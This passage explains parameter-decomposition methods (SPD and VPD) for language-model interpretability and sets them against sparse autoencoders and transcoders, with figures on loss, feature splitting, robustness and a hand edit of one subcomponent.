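APD only estimates whether the criterion holds. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), by Bushnaq and colleagues, tests it during training by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant parts. It starts by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

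W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from its direction V and writes to its direction U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents take far less memory than APD's full-sized components, but researchers have to group them into full components afterwards.

Small extra networks then predict a causal importance g for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay fully on, and 0 means that it should be removable. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m:

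m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

The mask therefore lies between g and 1. If g is 0.95, SPD can weaken the subcomponent by up to 5%, and if g is 0, by any amount. The masked matrix is

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_C U_C V_Cᵀ

and training reduces the difference D between the outputs f of the original and masked networks:

masked reconstruction loss = D(f(x | W), f(x | W′))

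Setting every g to 1 would make this loss small without identifying anything as unimportant, so SPD adds a penalty on importance, summed over all subcomponents:

importance penalty = |g₁|ᵖ + |g₂|ᵖ + … + |g_C|ᵖ, with p > 0

Splitting a necessary subcomponent in two would increase this penalty, because the network would need both halves and each would have an importance near 1. Random masks would also quickly reveal the ten copies, because the contribution would typically be wrong by about 2.7 times its correct size.

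On the toy model of superposition, SPD recovered the true directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000 in both settings, and with lengths 0.993 and 1.010 times the correct values. The shrinkage disappeared because the penalty applies to g, not to the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested for splitting by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network with 5 features in 2 dimensions. SPD used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for this matrix, the minimum for a matrix of rank two, while APD failed on this network.

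One of SPD's results also contradicted APD's. In the 50-neuron network, APD had divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, in effect a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that APD's result was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They had been unsure which answer was right, so the "known" mechanisms in this test were partly a guess. SPD can also produce this false split if the importance penalty is too strong, but the reconstruction error then rises, which gives researchers some warning. The VPD paper reports that the false splitting largely disappears if training never allows masks below zero. SPD also worked on networks with two and three layers, but the results there depended on the random starting point.

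### VPD: worst-case masks and a frequency penalty

Random masks can miss errors that mostly cancel out. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unimportant each affect the output, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, but removing only the negative half changes it by 5. VPD therefore also trains on masks that an optimiser has adjusted to make the reconstruction error as large as possible. Bushnaq devised this loss, with some input from Linda Linsefors.

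VPD also ensures that the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents contains nothing the network needs. It treats this remainder as an extra component whose importance is always zero, so the optimiser can remove any part of it.

An unrestricted search for the worst masks would be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused circuits each add a little noise, and the optimiser could keep only the noise that pushes the output in one direction, as with the 100 subcomponents above. This noise differs from input to input, whereas a false decomposition like the ten copies fails on many inputs under the same masks. For evaluation, VPD therefore requires the optimiser to use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. In training, VPD updates one set of values from batch to batch, which takes less compute.

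The restriction fits how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same subcomponents on every input, and that choice is unlikely to match the noise on any particular text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

The second main addition deals with subcomponents that do two jobs. Lee Sharkey, who led the VPD project, noticed that some took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along the direction they read or against it. The importance penalty doesn't discourage this, because one subcomponent that is important on eight tokens costs the same as two that are important on four tokens each. VPD adds a frequency penalty, which for each subcomponent is proportional to

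N × log₂(1 + N)

where N is the sum of |g|ᵖ over the tokens in a batch, or roughly the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is important. The single subcomponent now costs 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4, and the pair costs 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6.

### What the method still does not measure

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy measure" for their real goal, a short description of the computation. A network might use only a few simple subcomponents on an input, but those subcomponents could interact in complicated ways when their outputs pass through the neurons' nonlinearities.

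Rank is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. In one theoretical construction, a network contains 64 separate rank-one circuits, but groups of eight add up to matrices that still have rank one, so rank gives no reason to separate them. Braun and colleagues had also noted that a network that spreads a computation across several layers may get a higher total rank than one that does essentially the same computation in a single layer.

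The frequency penalty fixes the first of these problems, but Bushnaq and colleagues chose its exact form largely by trial and error and expect there may be others. They say that developing a principled, general-purpose measure of a subcomponent's simplicity is an open problem.

This gap resembles the one that Bushnaq criticises in SAEs, since neither approach minimises the complexity of the network's causal graph. It is probably less serious when decomposing weights, because parameter components must add up to the network's own weights and pass the removal tests. A poor measure of simplicity is therefore more likely to group real parts of the network awkwardly than to introduce structure that exists only in the data.

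## Measurements on language models: lost performance, feature splitting and robustness

Bushnaq's criticism of SAEs on real language models starts with a simple test. Researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and record the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

### Loss recovered and compute recovered

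Many SAE papers report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with setting all of the layer's activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the SAE) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE's reconstruction and 13 with the activations set to zero. The SAE then recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, even though the probability the model typically gives the correct token has fallen from about 14% to about 5%. The score is high because zeroing the activations damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

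Bushnaq prefers to measure lost performance by how much compute it would take to train a model that performs only as well as the one with the SAE inserted. In 2024, the best result he knew of was about 10% of the original model's compute, for an SAE with 16 million latents in a single layer of GPT-4. He guessed that for most SAEs the figure was between 1% and 10%, or lower. Studying circuits requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which may reduce performance even more. An SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

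Other researchers agreed that loss recovered is misleading, but one guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and wanted people to judge them by how much they help with practical tasks. They also noted that converting a loss into compute requires a scaling curve, which is hard to get right. A low score shows that the SAE has left a lot out, but Bushnaq accepts that a high score wouldn't prove much, since raw neurons would score perfectly.

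### Random networks and random dictionaries

If SAE latents reflect what a model has learned, they should get much worse when someone randomises the model's weights. In the 2023 discussion of the animal-drawing network, one researcher described trying this with Aaron Mueller and David Bau on Pythia-70m, a small language model. The SAEs for the random network looked bad: the most interesting latents each responded to a single token, such as "man", and most latents were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. When the team kept the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into the model's first activations, the best latents responded to small groups of related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". The SAEs for the trained network looked much better.

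This informal result favoured SAEs, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a less encouraging result from a larger test, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in a text. The scores for random and trained networks were often similar. A control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise scored close to chance, so the test could detect latents with no pattern. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer at 70 million parameters and smaller in larger models, which may explain why the earlier test looked better for SAEs.

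However, the scores didn't reflect a difference between the trained and random networks. In trained networks, the latents in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as you would expect of more abstract features, while in random networks they responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent that fires only on "man" is easy to explain, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing. This result counts against using such scores as evidence for SAEs, but it doesn't show that the latents of trained networks are artefacts.

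Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Some of their SAEs had a fixed random encoder or decoder. In others, each latent's direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, these restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

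| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The SAEs with movable directions were only partly random. A vector of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6, which could carry useful information. But if the exact directions mattered much to these tests, the restriction should have worsened the results more.

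Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs found 7–9% of the directions, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, but BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number, found 3 of the 3,200.

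Most of the SAEs here failed to find the structure of the activations, whereas the SAE in Bushnaq's thought experiments finds structure that is really in the activations but that the network doesn't use.

### Stitching, meta-SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs

SAE researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would approach a complete list of basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with two methods. One was SAE stitching, in which they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and they could swap it for the smaller SAE's version.

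They found both kinds. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a 768-latent SAE. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features, and feature splitting explains only part of what changes as dictionaries grow.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are basic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

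The pieces aren't necessarily basic either. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and its training favors sparse descriptions, as any SAE's does. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a post about this work, says it would not be surprising if the pieces were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for everything, and recommend trying several to find one that suits the task. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants a tool, but following it means giving up on reading the network's own variables from the dictionary.

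Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to prevent splitting and a related problem called absorption, in which a general latent fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. For example, a latent for female names might stop responding to "Lily" once the SAE has a separate "Lily" latent. Their Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. The largest has 65,536 latents, and the smallest consists of the first 2,048 of these. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, so the early latents have to cover general concepts even after the later ones have specialised.

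On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent to represent a word's first letter, whereas the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Larger Matryoshka dictionaries did at least as well as smaller ones on almost all of the tests, while other designs often got worse as they grew. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these problems come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits of SAEs.

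This is a strong answer to the complaint about splitting, but not to Bushnaq's main objection, because a Matryoshka SAE still learns only from one layer's activations. The design also assumes that features form a hierarchy. When Korznikov and colleagues tested it on their artificial data, which had no hierarchy, it was one of the three designs that found only 7–9% of the directions.

### Decomposing a whole language model

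Researchers had applied parameter decomposition to language models on a small scale before VPD. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied a modified version of SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the ones specific to an athlete's name made the model much less likely to predict the right sport, but it still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for golf's most famous athlete. With only two sentences, they couldn't test whether the model reuses the same subcomponents across many texts.

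Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose all of their 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding and unembedding matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed live, meaning that their average causal importance was above one millionth. The model used about 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

They then measured how well the model worked with different subcomponents switched on. Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original model's training at which it first reached the same loss:

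| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks on the unimportant ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents correspond to the 11.8% result. Random masks do better because they leave the supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly on. Bushnaq and colleagues consider 8–27% good compared with the 10% for GPT-4, because they decomposed a whole model, while the GPT-4 SAE replaced only one layer.

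They warn that this comparison assumes the two models were similarly close to making the best use of their training compute. This assumption matters a lot because a 0.01 rise in loss is equivalent to training this model with 18% less compute. By the standard Bushnaq applied to SAEs in 2024, VPD's sparse description also loses most of the model's performance.

VPD makes progress on attention layers, which move information between tokens and have been hard for activation-based methods to break down. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this behaviour, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. A researcher studying one head at a time could easily miss a mechanism spread over several.

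### Feature splitting and repeated runs

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD resists splitting in practice by giving it between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed roughly constant. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens, so these counts aren't comparable with the 9,972 above. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

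They also checked whether the extra latents were split versions of old ones. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57.0% had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

This check is less convincing than the live counts. Two parts match if their output directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5, but the best match for a VPD subcomponent averages only 0.48 even between runs that differ only in their random seed. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match, which would keep the splitting figure low whether or not VPD splits features.

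Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, agree much better between seeds, scoring 0.81 if they handle one layer and 0.61 if their latents write to several. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, score only 0.44 and 0.35 respectively. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much weight to give this, because a network might have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, VPD can still find real mechanisms, but researchers should be careful about calling any one list of subcomponents the network's mechanisms.

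### Transcoders under equal conditions

The paper's direct comparisons are all with transcoders, so they don't show how VPD would do against SAEs on the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, and measured the increase in loss. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, under all three ways of counting active parts.

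That advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the final output too. One set of transcoders with 16 active latents per layer increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the performance of these transcoders depended on the conditions they were trained under. Those trained on clean activations from the original model increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders. Others were trained with such errors and did badly on clean activations. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every case.

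Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the layers. This seems right, and it matters more for their purposes than the lost advantage, since a faithful copy of a layer shouldn't depend on other transcoders' errors. Transcoders trained on one layer at a time were more robust, but still increased the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 when used together.

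VPD's subcomponents were about as readable as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way. To test readability, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activated the same subcomponent or latent, plus one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD became competitive only after they ignored causal importances below 0.1. They justify this filter by saying it hardly affects performance, since the compute recovered falls only from 11.8% to 11.3%. VPD beat the transcoders trained on the final output in readability.

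### Worst-case masks and a hand edit

VPD's least favourable results come from the test it was designed to pass. An optimiser searched for the worst masks to share across a batch of 128 texts. The divergence between the outputs of the original and masked models was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8 on the usual form of this measure, so by 160 steps the masked model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

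Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, but they think much more is achievable. They don't know whether this decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to be combined. The shared masks also make it harder to attribute the failure to noise peculiar to one input.

In one of their examples, the model correctly predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". A graph of only 14 subcomponents reproduces the prediction if everything else is off, but it fails completely under worst-case masks. Even for the shorter text "< u", a graph chosen to withstand such masks has 162 subcomponents.

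Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing one subcomponent. It was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and they changed its output direction so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. They compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby tokens but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both.

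They deliberately chose an easy case, in which a few subcomponents dealt only with emoticons, so the edit shows that the method can work but not that it is better than fine-tuning. However, the LoRA baseline relied partly on VPD, because the researchers used the subcomponent's causal importance to pick the training examples. They suggest that editing by hand may be more useful where labelled examples are hard to get, or where people need to understand what the edit does.
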